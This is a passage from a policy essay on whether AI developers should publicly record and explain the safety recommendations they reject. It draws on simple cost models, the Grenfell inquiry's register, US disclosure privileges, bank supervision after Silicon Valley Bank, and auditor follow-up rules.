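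Finally, a dated record lets people judge a decision more fairly after an accident. Once critics know what happened, they tend to find clear warnings everywhere, while companies tend to remember the warnings as vague. A record from before the accident limits both tendencies. It might show that the company ignored good advice, or that it had a sound reason for rejecting the advice and was unlucky. A sealed record that investigators could open would provide most of this benefit, but publication also prevents the company from quietly rewriting the record and lets people who never knew of the warning find it.

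### What a rejection costs the company

Publication could also change decisions without persuading anyone, by making rejection more expensive. A simple model shows when this would work.

Suppose a safeguard would cost a company C and prevent an accident that otherwise has probability p. The accident would cost the company L, including damages and lost customers. A company that considers only its own costs rejects the safeguard when C is greater than pL, its expected loss. Publication adds a cost D to each rejection, from bad press, questions from investors or the resignation of a few researchers. The company then rejects the safeguard only when C is greater than pL + D.

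In the filter case, suppose the month's delay would cost the company $10 million, and there is a 1% chance of an accident that would cost it $400 million. The expected loss from an accident is $4 million, so the company rejects the delay. If publishing the rejection costs another $3 million, rejecting costs $7 million in total, which is still less than delaying. If publishing costs $7 million, the total is $11 million and the company delays. The decision changes when the cost of publication (D) reaches $6 million, the difference between the cost of delay (C) and the expected loss (pL).

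D can be large enough to deter a company even if hardly anyone reads the rejection when it is published. Suppose the rejection causes only $1 million of bad press, but after an accident it would be dated proof that the company had known of the danger, which would add $600 million to its losses. If the chance of an accident is 1%, that adds $6 million to the expected cost of rejecting, and D is $7 million.

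However, a higher D is not always better. The company's own loss leaves out the harm to other people. If an accident would cost everyone, including the company, a total of $2 billion, the $10 million delay prevents $20 million of expected harm, so the company should accept it. If the total would be only $600 million, the delay prevents $6 million, so the company should reject it. A D of $7 million makes the company delay in both cases. To get both decisions right, D would have to equal the expected harm to other people, which is $16 million in the first case and $2 million in the second. The public can only come close to this if it can tell bad rejections from good ones, and it needs the reasons to do that.

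The company could also avoid receiving the recommendation by leaving safeguards out of a review's scope, as OpenAI's guidelines for the gpt-oss review did, whatever the motive. The total cost of avoidance, E, includes the expected loss of $4 million because the company still lacks the safeguard. If arranging a narrower review and losing some useful advice costs another $2 million, E is $6 million.

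| Cost of publication (D) | Accept (C) | Reject (pL + D) | Avoid (E) | Choice if avoidance is impossible | Choice if avoidance is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10m | $4m | $6m | Reject | Reject |
| $3m | $10m | $7m | $6m | Reject | Avoid |
| $7m | $10m | $11m | $6m | Accept | Avoid |

When E is the smallest of the three costs, the rule fails and leaves the company less safe than before, because its executives no longer even hear the advice. In this example, the company starts avoiding recommendations once D passes $2 million, well before the $6 million at which it would have accepted the delay. Publication leads it to accept only if avoidance would cost more than $10 million in total. Designers of a publication rule should therefore work at least as hard to make avoidance expensive as to make rejection embarrassing.

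The model treats p as known, but reviewers and executives probably disagree about p more than about anything else. An executive who thinks the chance of an accident is 0.1% sees an expected loss of only $400,000, and would reject the delay even if D were $7 million. Publishing his reason would at least reveal the disagreement and let others examine his estimate. The model also assumes that the evaluator gives the same advice whether or not the public will read it, which is doubtful.

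### The Grenfell recommendation

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry made one of the clearest official calls for publishing rejections. Led by Sir Martin Moore-Bick, it investigated the fire of 14 June 2017 that killed 72 people in a London block of flats. Its final report, published in September 2024, made 58 recommendations. Recommendation 25 was that the law should require the government to keep a public record of recommendations from public inquiries, coroners and parliamentary select committees, and of the steps it took in response. If the government rejected a recommendation, it "should record its reasons for doing so". The government would also report to Parliament every year.

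The British government doesn't have to give reasons for rejecting a public inquiry's recommendations, and the inquiry can't pursue the matter because it ceases to exist once it reports, as the Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* explains. Select committees could follow up but rarely do. They had reviewed implementation for only six of 68 inquiries since 1990, according to a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Inquiries* (2025).

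In its February 2025 *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response*, the UK government accepted recommendation 25 "in principle". It promised an online record of recommendations made by public inquiries since 2024, and said it would consider making the record a lasting legal requirement. It left out coroners' reports because the judiciary already publishes them, but gave no reason for leaving out select committees or earlier inquiries. In a statement quoted by Out-Law News, the government said the record was necessary because some past governments had responded to recommendations in a "piecemeal and opaque way".

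Bereaved families and their supporters had reason to care about the omissions. A 2009 fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, had killed six people. Deborah Coles of the charity INQUEST told a parliamentary committee that a coroner's recommendation after that fire had met with "utter contempt", according to Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2025). She objected that the government's plan relied on self-reporting, excluded older recommendations and did not bring together those from inquests, inquiries and select committees.

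The record went online in July 2025 with the Grenfell and infected blood inquiries. The UK government's *Public Inquiries* (2025) says each inquiry's dashboard will show the recommendations, the government's response and progress in carrying them out. The government added the Covid-19 inquiry that November, and the Cabinet Office's *Cranston Inquiry recommendations* (2026) shows that it added another inquiry in October 2026.

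But the government also decided for itself when it was done. In the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's February report, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (2026), officials cited the dashboards and declared recommendation 25 closed and "fully discharged". They did not mention the legal duty the inquiry had asked for. The UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) lists the recommendation as "Complete" and, in the same row, as accepted only "In principle". The government had carried out only part of the recommendation, which amounts to a partial rejection, but the word "Complete" does not show that.

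The same problem affects the whole Grenfell dashboard. The UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 recommendations* (2025) lets users search for recommendations accepted in full or in principle, but it lists no rejections because the government and the other organisations responsible accepted all 58. An AI company could also accept recommendations "in principle" and so have no rejections to publish.

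Members of both houses of Parliament have asked for more than a public record of recommendations. Lord Carter of Haslemere told a minister that such a record is not the same as robust scrutiny of whether the government implements them, as Parallel Parliament's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry* records. A committee of MPs called for an independent mechanism so that the government would not be left "marking its own homework", according to Designing Buildings' *Call for Government to introduce independent national oversight mechanism for Grenfell recommendations*.

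Two other British arrangements give someone outside the government a larger role. If an institution does not publish a response to the Covid-19 inquiry, the inquiry asks why, announces that it has asked and publishes any reply, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*. Coroners issued 713 reports on preventing future deaths in 2024, and the Chief Coroner's Office publishes the names of recipients who fail to respond. In both cases, an institution can't hide a recommendation by ignoring it. METR's separate account of the gpt-oss review provided a similar check on OpenAI.

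### How far proposals for AI companies go

Most proposals for transparency in AI concern evidence about risk. In June 2025 METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which gives its views on what information outsiders need about those risks. Transformer finds that advocates of transparency repeatedly ask for benchmark results, survey data, forecasts and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A company could publish all of this without revealing that it had rejected anyone's advice. Outside experts could work out what the company should have done, but not whether anyone had told it so before the release.

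METR's own reviews go further than a call for information about risk requires, because they put its criticisms on record. It has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one in October on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one in November on automated research. Readers can compare both reviews with Anthropic's next report, but may still have to infer what the company rejected.

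*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more thorough check, in which independent auditors would verify companies' safety claims and assess their practices using confidential information such as internal decision records and staff interviews. The audits would cover how a company makes safety decisions as well as how its models behave. An auditor with this access could discover that executives had rejected an employee's advice, even if nobody outside the company knew. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion.

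Brundage and colleagues agree with supporters of publication that outsiders can't rely on what a company chooses to disclose, but their main remedy is expert access. They argue that transparency alone can't justify trust, because many important details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. An audit report would include the auditor's recommendations for fixing problems. Companies could respond to draft findings, and the final audit record would include their responses "where appropriate", so that readers could see their objections and how the auditors dealt with them. This is close to a written response to recommendations, but it concerns the auditor's findings, and the proposed contents of an audit report don't include the company's decision on each recommendation.

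The public would also see only a standard summary of the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions. The full report would go to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. If an auditor recommended a delay and the company refused, the board might read about it, but the public summary would not have to mention it. The paper also suggests a public tracker showing each company's policies, applicable regulations, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. The tracker could easily list recommendations and responses too, but the paper does not include them.

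Under the proposal, a company could publish a summary of its audit with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. METR did something similar in its assessment of four companies, stating that, except where it said otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such statements would be useful for a register, because if a company had to keep some rejected recommendations confidential, an auditor could confirm how many it had left out and how serious they were.

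### When rejection is the right decision

Reviewers don't have to fund or staff the measures they recommend. An evaluator may lose her reputation if she misses a danger, but nobody is likely to blame her for a month's delay that turned out to be unnecessary, so she has good reason to recommend anything that might help. The executive has to pay for each measure and take engineers away from other work, possibly including other safety work. If he received 20 recommendations that each cost $10 million and prevented $6 million of expected harm, accepting them all would cost $80 million more than the harm prevented. A company that rejects many recommendations may therefore be making good decisions.

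The Grenfell responses include reservations of this kind. The inquiry wanted gas companies to check certain valves at least every three years. The government replied that some situations might call for more frequent checks and others for less frequent ones. The inquiry also wanted emergency services and local authorities to have a legal duty to maintain partnerships with voluntary, community and faith groups. The groups, unlike the inquiry, would have had to do some of the work of these partnerships. The government worried that this would burden them, especially the small ones, and consulted on the duty before deciding.

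These examples also show why the objection doesn't defeat the case for publication. The government explained its doubts in a few sentences, and a gas engineer or a charity can judge whether those doubts make sense. A duty to publish a reason leaves the company free to reject the advice. Executives are biased too, because they don't bear the full cost of rejecting a safeguard. In the $2 billion accident, the company would lose $400 million and other people would lose $1.6 billion. Outsiders can more easily allow for both biases if they can read both the recommendation and the reply.

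The objection is a reason not to treat every rejection as misconduct. If the public punished sound rejections as harshly as reckless ones, companies would adopt safeguards that weren't worthwhile, or avoid asking for advice. Reviewers could help by estimating the resources their recommendations would require. Readers could see from the high-urgency labels in the gpt-oss review which recommendations the reviewers thought mattered most, but not how hard they would be to carry out.

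### Counting rejections without weighing them

Readers may look only at the number of rejections. In November 2026 Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice, a campaign group, launched its own tracker of the government's responses to the Covid-19 inquiry. The group assesses the commitments and actions on each recommendation, but in Care Rights UK's *Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* it summarises the results as totals: of 36 recommendations, 11 are on track, 19 lack full commitments or necessary action, and six "have been rejected altogether". Someone who reads only that summary can't tell whether the six would have saved many lives or whether the government had good reasons for rejecting them.

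OpenAI's figures for gpt-oss are just as easy to misuse. A critic could correctly report that the company rejected half of its reviewers' recommendations, and a supporter could correctly report that it adopted three-quarters of the urgent ones. Readers couldn't tell from either figure whether OpenAI was right to keep ProtocolQA.

Counting rejections also penalises companies that seek more advice. Suppose one company receives 100 recommendations and rejects 20, while another receives five and rejects one. Both reject 20%, but a journalist can list 20 rejections for the first company and only one for the second, and a company that consults nobody has none to list. In the model, counting raises D for every rejection, including sound ones, which makes avoidance more attractive.

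Crude counts still have some value. Bereaved families have a strong reason to press ministers for answers, and a total can draw attention to entries that nobody would otherwise read. If the register gives the recommendations and reasons in full, specialists can then correct a misleading total. An expert could read a list as short as the one from the gpt-oss review in an afternoon. But specialists may not reach the people who saw the headline. The problem of counting is therefore harder to solve than that of reviewers who ignore costs, because a company can answer those reviewers with a good reason, which someone who reads only the total won't see.

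## The case for confidentiality, or for telling only those who can act

An unfair headline about a rejected recommendation can also hurt the person who made it. In the filter case, the evaluator wrote her advice for one executive. If a newspaper printed it, colleagues might blame her for the bad press, and if the release then went smoothly, readers might remember her as someone who raised a false alarm. Knowing this, she might write a milder recommendation or none at all. Some opponents of publication want to keep advice private so that people will give it frankly.

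Others object that publication sends the advice to the wrong people. The public can't postpone a release, but a board or a regulator might be able to, so these critics would rather inform someone with that power. Many people who hold this view also want confidentiality to protect frankness, but an arrangement can achieve one aim without the other. For example, sealing a hospital committee's minutes protects frankness even if nobody can make the hospital follow the committee's advice.

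### Legal protection for frank advice

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request records from a federal agency. Exemption 5 lets the agency withhold some internal memos, including those covered by the deliberative process privilege. This privilege protects recommendations, drafts and other opinions that officials wrote before the agency made its decision. It generally doesn't protect plain facts or the document explaining the agency's decision.

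The Supreme Court drew this line between advice and explanation in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). It added that an agency can no longer use the exemption to withhold an internal memo once it expressly adopts the memo as its reasons for a decision. Advice an agency accepts can therefore become public, while advice it rejects stays private. Supporters of publication want AI companies to do nearly the reverse and publish the safety recommendations they reject.

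In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court held that two US wildlife agencies could withhold draft opinions that a proposed environmental rule on industrial cooling water was likely to jeopardise protected species. Staff had written the drafts in 2013, but their superiors neither approved them nor sent them to the Environmental Protection Agency, which had proposed the rule. The agencies kept talking, the rule changed, and the final opinion found no jeopardy. Defenders of confidentiality can cite the case because the staff's warning may have helped to change the rule without being published. But the public could not read the drafts to judge whether the changes went far enough.

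An AI company doesn't need this privilege, since nobody can make a freedom of information request to a private company. But the privilege gives defenders of confidentiality a precedent, because a government that made AI companies publish rejected advice would be demanding more of them than of its own agencies. It also suggests a compromise in which a company could publish the executive's written response explaining the decision and keep the evaluator's own words private. An explanation of why the executive refused a month's delay would almost certainly reveal that someone had proposed it, but it wouldn't have to identify the evaluator or quote her.

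Some courts have extended similar protection to private organisations through the self-critical analysis privilege. The privilege began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a malpractice suit over a patient's death. The patient's estate asked for records of staff meetings at which doctors had reviewed the case. A federal judge in Washington refused the request. He reasoned that doctors would stop criticising each other's work if lawyers could later use the criticism in court, and that patients would then get worse care. The estate could have overcome the privilege only by showing exceptional need.

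Other courts have been wary of the idea. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect routine safety reviews that a company carries out before an accident, reasoning that companies have many other reasons to look for hazards, such as avoiding injuries and lawsuits. A pre-release evaluation of an AI model resembles these reviews more than it resembles a hospital's discussion of a death, which weakens the support *Bredice* gives AI companies.

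Congress gave hospitals firmer protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, which studies such reports and advises hospitals on avoiding further errors. With narrow exceptions, nobody can subpoena the analysis or use it in court, and people who disclose it improperly face fines. The protection doesn't cover medical records, and hospitals must still make any reports that other laws require. An equivalent rule for AI companies would protect what staff concluded from test results but leave the results themselves open to disclosure.

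Confidential reporting to a patient safety organisation is a sensible way to learn from mistakes, because a nurse can describe her own error without giving a plaintiff evidence. But it does little to hold a hospital to account, because the organisation can't make the hospital follow its advice, and patients won't find out if the hospital ignores it.

In *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court doubted that disclosure silences reviewers. The university had denied tenure to Rosalie Tung, an associate professor, who alleged discrimination by race, sex and national origin. The commission, which investigates such charges, demanded her file and those of five men she said had been treated better. The university withheld the confidential evaluations, arguing that reviewers would be less frank if others could read them. It relied on the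 Court's own remark in *United States v. Nixon* (1974) that people who expect publication "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances".

The justices unanimously ruled for the commission. They accepted that some reviewers might become less candid, but thought that others might back up their criticism with specific examples to protect themselves against accusations of bias. They called the harm speculative, partly because some institutions already reviewed their staff without confidentiality.

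The ruling is weaker evidence for publication than that sentence suggests. The justices had no measurements of how reviewers behave, and ruled as they did mainly because they were unwilling to create a privilege that Congress had left out of the law. They also ordered disclosure only to an agency whose employees could face criminal penalties for publicising the files before proceedings began. A reviewer might accept an investigator reading her words but still object to a newspaper printing them.

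But the case also shows a weakness in publishing only the decision-maker's reasons. The university had offered a letter explaining why its committee turned Tung down. The commission replied that it could not tell whether the stated reason was a pretext unless it read the evaluations and compared her file with the men's. An AI executive's written response raises the same problem, so someone has to be able to check it against the original advice.

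### When a reviewer would speak

The university and the Court disagree about how a reviewer weighs the benefits of speaking against the drawbacks. Suppose the evaluator in the filter case values the month's delay at 100 and rates the awkwardness and career damage of asking for it on the same scale. She speaks if the chance that the company will listen, multiplied by 100, is greater than the harm to her. In private, the chance is 20% and the harm is 15. Since 0.2 × 100 is 20, she speaks.

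Publication could raise her chance, because the company would pay more for rejecting her, and could also raise her cost, because more people would know what she said. The result depends on which rises more:

| Setting | Chance of success | Chance × 100 | Cost to her | Choice | Value at which speaking breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 20% | 20 | 15 | Speaks | 75 |
| Public, moderate cost | 40% | 40 | 30 | Speaks | 75 |
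| Public, high cost | 40% | 40 | 50 | Silent | 125 |

The last column is the cost divided by the chance. When publication doubles both, the break-even value stays at 75, and she raises the same concerns. She raises fewer concerns only if publication multiplies her cost by more than it multiplies her chance, and we can't determine from theory alone whether it will.

If the cost does rise to 50, she drops the concerns she values between 75 and 125 but still raises the gravest ones. The concerns she drops could include serious ones, because a grave danger may look moderate at first. Before GPT-4o's April 2025 update, expert testers had only an impression that the model was slightly off, and that impression turned out to matter. They might have kept it to themselves if they had been required to put their names to it in public.

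She could also soften her advice instead of withholding it. Suppose she could suggest only that the company monitor long conversations, an outcome she values at 40. Making this suggestion costs her 5, published or not, because it offends nobody. It has the same chance of success as asking for the delay. In private, asking for the delay leaves her with 20 − 15 = 5 and the mild suggestion leaves her with 8 − 5 = 3, so she asks for the delay. With publication at the moderate cost, the delay leaves her with 40 − 30 = 10 and the mild suggestion with 16 − 5 = 11, so she makes the mild suggestion instead. Readers of the public register would see a recommendation and perhaps a prompt acceptance, but they would not know that she had wanted the company to wait.

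The numbers would differ between reviewers. An employee hoping for promotion has more to lose than a university researcher, whose reputation may benefit from a well-argued public criticism. An organisation that needs continued access to companies lies somewhere between them, as METR acknowledged when it said it had left out some unflattering claims. The chance of success could also fall, because an executive who would give way in private may refuse to do so in public.

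Economists have studied a similar problem in models of career concerns, in which experts want to look able to future employers. Andrea Prat, in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), distinguished between observing what an expert does and observing how it turns out. If the employer can see what the expert does, the expert may ignore useful private information and do what people expect of an able expert. The decision gets worse, and the employer learns less about who is able. Prat found conditions under which the employer does better by committing not to observe the expert's actions.

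Most AI releases don't cause disasters. If readers therefore expect competent evaluators to approve releases, an evaluator who sees a faint sign of danger may keep quiet. In a profession that admires warnings, she might instead recommend delays she doesn't believe in. Knowing the outcomes would help readers correct for this, but disasters are rare, and when a company delays a release, nobody learns what would have happened without the delay. Readers would have to judge evaluators largely by their advice, which is when Prat's problem arises.

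Gilat Levy's *Decision Making in Committees* (2007) gives a reason to expect the opposite effect. In Levy's model, members whose individual votes stay secret tend to follow the bias in the voting rule. If a reform needs a large majority, they vote against it more often, and publishing their votes makes reform more likely. A safety committee that needed four of five votes to recommend a delay might therefore recommend more delays if it published each vote. Levy also found that secrecy can lead to better decisions when the committee has the right voting rule. Experiments on how people review when others will read their words can provide better evidence than either model about which effect is larger.

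### Bank supervisors and Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors in the United States generally keep their findings confidential but have the power to enforce them. Examiners from the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) read banks' internal records and question their staff. When Federal Reserve examiners find a weakness, they send the bank a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent, and expect the bank to fix it. The bank generally can't disclose the finding without permission. If it fails to act, the regulator can seek an informal agreement and then move to formal orders and fines. Formal orders are normally public, so a bank that ignores a finding may have the problem made public.

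The examiner is therefore in a much stronger position than the evaluator in the filter case, who can only hope that the executive listens. The examiner's agency can eventually compel the bank to act. In the model of the reviewer's choice, this power raises the chance of success without making anything public.

Bank regulators also have a special reason for secrecy. Depositors who read that examiners are worried may withdraw their money, and even a sound bank can fail if enough of them do so at once. A newspaper report that someone wanted more tests doesn't make an AI model more dangerous unless the report helps attackers. The finding in the filter case would help them, since it explains how to get a dangerous request past the filter. This argument justifies keeping an exploitable weakness secret until the company fixes it, but not keeping every rejected recommendation secret.

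Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes the argument about attackers and adds that some details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. Commercial sensitivity is a real concern, but a company can invoke it much more broadly than the risk of helping attackers, and outsiders can't easily tell when the claim is unjustified.

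The supervisors' power did not save Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology companies. It failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The Federal Reserve released documents from the bank's supervisory file, which would normally have stayed confidential, because it decided that the public interest outweighed the need for secrecy. Reuters reported that the bank had 31 open findings on its safety and soundness, three times the average for a bank of its size.

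Some of the 31 findings were about cybersecurity or the management of outside suppliers, not what brought the bank down, so the total is as crude a measure as a count of rejected recommendations. But examiners had identified a relevant weakness 16 months before the run. A table in the Federal Reserve's review includes an urgent finding, opened in November 2021, on liquidity risk, the danger that a bank can't meet withdrawals.

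The Federal Reserve's (2023) review, published that April, blamed the bank's directors and managers first. It also concluded that supervisors had underestimated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and had done too little about the ones they found. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action, and the bank failed before they delivered it, according to a passage quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended that supervisors give weight to forward-looking risks as well as financial indicators. AI regulators would need to do the same, since a model's past record may reveal little about what its successor can do.

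Confidentiality restrained even the officials who had the power to act. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised his bank. ABA Banking Journal (2023) reports that senior officials considered removing him from the board once they were discussing a downgrade of the bank's ratings, but left him there because his removal might have revealed confidential information.

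Publishing the liquidity finding in 2021 might have led investors to press the bank to fix it while it still had time. It might also have led depositors to flee earlier, from this bank or from healthier ones with similar findings. Nobody can say which would have happened. But the failure does show that a regulator with enough information and power can still act too slowly, and that secrecy keeps outsiders from noticing.

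Secrecy also let the Federal Reserve decide what the public learned about its own mistakes. A witness with ties to the Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that the material released so far was "both selective and incomplete". He said it glossed over how and why some supervisory decisions were made, and who made them. Banks have an interest in blaming supervisors, but outsiders couldn't check his claim without the unreleased material.

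### Loosening supervisory secrecy

Two of the three banking regulators proposed relaxing these rules in 2026. Under plans that the FDIC announced in June and the OCC in August, banks could share confidential findings with certain people without asking permission each time. The conditions are much narrower than ABA Banking Journal's *OCC proposes new requirements for releasing confidential information* (2026) implies when it describes the change as letting banks "publicly share" the information.

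Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) lists those with whom banks could share supervisory findings, including affiliated companies, some service providers, candidates for senior executive jobs and possible merger partners. Most would have to sign confidentiality agreements. Under the OCC's plan, a bank could tell no more than two possible partners for a given merger. After 25 years, the FDIC's plan would let banks disclose findings, and the OCC's would allow disclosure in response to freedom of information requests. Either disclosure would come far too late to affect the decision that a finding concerned.

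These proposals would inform more of the people who can act, but still not the public. A merger partner that learns of an unresolved finding about a bank can lower its offer or walk away, so ignoring the examiners can hurt the bank even though depositors never hear about it. A business that plans to build its products on an AI model has similar leverage over the developer, and could ask in confidence which recommendations the developer had rejected. But its interests would overlap only partly with the public's. A hospital buying an AI system, for example, would worry about errors in diagnosis but have less reason to pay for stronger protection against biological weapons.

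The OCC's plan also allows banks to give findings to trade associations, which could combine them anonymously. AI companies could pool rejected recommendations in the same way. Readers would see, for instance, how often companies refuse to delay a release, though they couldn't hold any one company responsible.

### Taking an accepted risk to the board

Internal auditors have a more direct route for disagreements with executives. The Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards, in effect since January 2025, require the head of internal audit to talk to senior management when management accepts a risk greater than the organisation is willing to bear. If they don't resolve it, the head of internal audit must take it to the board, but has no duty to fix the problem.

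This rule would prevent a recommendation from being dropped before it reaches the board committee, as can happen under OpenAI's arrangements. It would also add to Anthropic's arrangements, under which the board receives reviewers' comments but isn't told what happened to each one. In the filter case, the evaluator would tell the executive that she still considered the risk unacceptable, and if he still refused to delay, the board would hear of it before the release. She could point to a professional duty, which should make objecting less risky for her.

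A board has power that the public lacks, but it represents the company. In the earlier example of a $2 billion accident, the delay costs the company more than it saves, so a board that thought only of shareholders would agree with the executive. But the delay is worth its cost when everyone's losses are counted, so a regulator responsible for the public should order it. Escalation to the board therefore works well when an executive is hiding a risk from the company's owners, but much less well when most of the harm would fall on other people.

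### Amodei's proposal for evaluators and a power to block

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that the government should go beyond transparency and have binding power to block releases. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that outside evaluators supply the information for such decisions. He wanted every leading AI company to give them ongoing access comparable to an employee's, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models.

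The most important difference from banking is that embedded evaluators can't order a company to do anything. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would add that power. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block commercial release, training or internal use. The plan also includes a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors, and limits on how fast the whole industry advances.

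A regulator's power over internal training matters because some rejected recommendations concern models that are never publicly released. If an executive continued a training run that an evaluator had recommended stopping, a regulator told that week could stop it, while an explanation published a year later would come too late.

But the regulator has to hear about rejected recommendations. Stanton's account mentions no duty to report them, and says sensitive information should go to "independent evaluators and/or regulators". If it went only to evaluators, they might learn that executives had refused to delay while the officials with power to intervene did not. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for how embedded evaluators should report what they find. A rule requiring evaluators to tell the regulator about serious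 rejected recommendations would get the information to officials who can act on it.

Amodei proposes a defined administrative process for government decisions to block a model, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". This resembles the distinction in freedom of information law between private advice and the public explanation of a decision. But unless the process also required officials to give reasons for letting a model proceed, the public might hear nothing when they sided with the company against its own evaluators.

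In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) challenges the assumption that experts can settle these questions in private. Banks have well-established measures of capital and liquidity, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity, therefore argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then form their own views and notice when an evaluator was incompetent or too friendly to the company. Competing companies could also learn from each other's methods, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons.

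Her argument is about evidence more than recommendations, and she accepts that some redactions are necessary. It still weakens the case for telling only a regulator. A regulator has to judge whether an evaluator's advice is right, and in a young science the people best able to help may work elsewhere. If the regulator wrongly agrees with the executive and both keep the advice confidential, nobody outside can correct them.

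METR's latest work at Anthropic shows that a reviewer with confidential access can disagree with a developer publicly without disclosing everything it saw. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly already crossed.

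It is uncertain whether a US regulator will gain the power to act on such a disagreement. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto it.

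## Does a duty to answer publicly change decisions? Inspectors general and safety boards

Most large federal agencies in the United States have an inspector general, an official who audits and investigates the agency from within, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the whole government for Congress. Neither can order an agency to change anything, so their position is roughly that of the evaluator in the filter case. But agencies have had to answer them in writing for decades, and the public can usually read both the recommendation and the reply. If a duty to answer changes decisions, their record should show it.

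### How an agency rejects an audit recommendation

Suppose an inspector general finds that a department keeps hazardous waste in drums that nobody checks, and recommends monthly inspections. The department thinks two inspections a year are enough.

The auditors first send the department a draft. Agencies usually get seven to 30 days to comment on GAO's drafts. Government auditing standards require the final report to include the officials' views and to explain why the auditors find any objection unconvincing. Readers can therefore find the recommendation, the objection and the rebuttal in one document. Readers of the gpt-oss review, by contrast, had to compare OpenAI's model card with a separate account from METR.

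Circular A-50, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), governs what happens next. The current version, *Transmittal of Revised OMB Circular A-50, Audit, Inspection, or Evaluation Follow-Up* (Young, 2024), replaced one from 1982 and generally gives managers 180 days from the final report to make a "management decision". If they agree with a recommendation, they set out what they will do and by when. If they disagree, they must explain why in writing, and give the legal basis if they argue that the law prevents them from following the recommendation.

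The circular is much weaker on how a dispute ends. A recommendation may count as "resolved" once management concludes that no corrective action is necessary. A senior agency official appointed by the agency's head then settles the matter. The inspector general can report a significant disagreement to this official, but the circular provides no appeal outside the agency. The department could reject the monthly inspections, write down its reasons and truthfully list the recommendation as resolved.

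Congress hears about the dispute by several routes. Inspectors general report by 30 April and 31 October each year to the head of their agency, who must send the report to congressional committees with comments. These reports identify older recommendations that the agency hasn't finished work on. If a problem is especially serious, the inspector general can write to the agency head at once, and the head then has seven days to forward the letter to Congress. When GAO makes a recommendation to an agency head, the agency must write to its oversight committees within 180 days, and to the committees that control its funding with its next budget request after that.

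The newest duty comes from the U.S. Congress' *Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act* (2019). Each agency's annual budget justification must now list the public recommendations from GAO and the agency's inspector general that have gone unimplemented for at least a year. The agency must also explain why it has not acted (Francis, 2019, *New Law Requires Agencies to Report on Outstanding IG Recommendations*). The list includes GAO recommendations with the status "closed, unimplemented", as in *GAO-IG Act Reporting for Budget Fiscal Year 2025* from OPM, the government's personnel office, so an agency can't avoid reporting a recommendation by waiting for GAO to close it. The agency must also reconcile its list with its inspector general's own reports, which makes omissions harder.

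This last duty works slowly. If the auditors publish their report on the drums in March and the budget goes to Congress every February, the recommendation is too recent for the first budget and appears in the second, 23 months after publication. An AI company might release several models in that time. The exchange printed in the original report is much more useful for influencing the decision, because it appears while managers are still making it.

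### How often agencies act

GAO checks how many of its recommendations agencies have implemented after four years. According to its annual performance reports, the share was about three-quarters in the early 2020s and 70% in fiscal year 2024. GAO had about 4,800 open recommendations in June 2023, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Inspectors general post their recommendations on a shared website, Oversight.gov, but each office decides what to recommend and when to close a recommendation, so a combined implementation rate would mean little.

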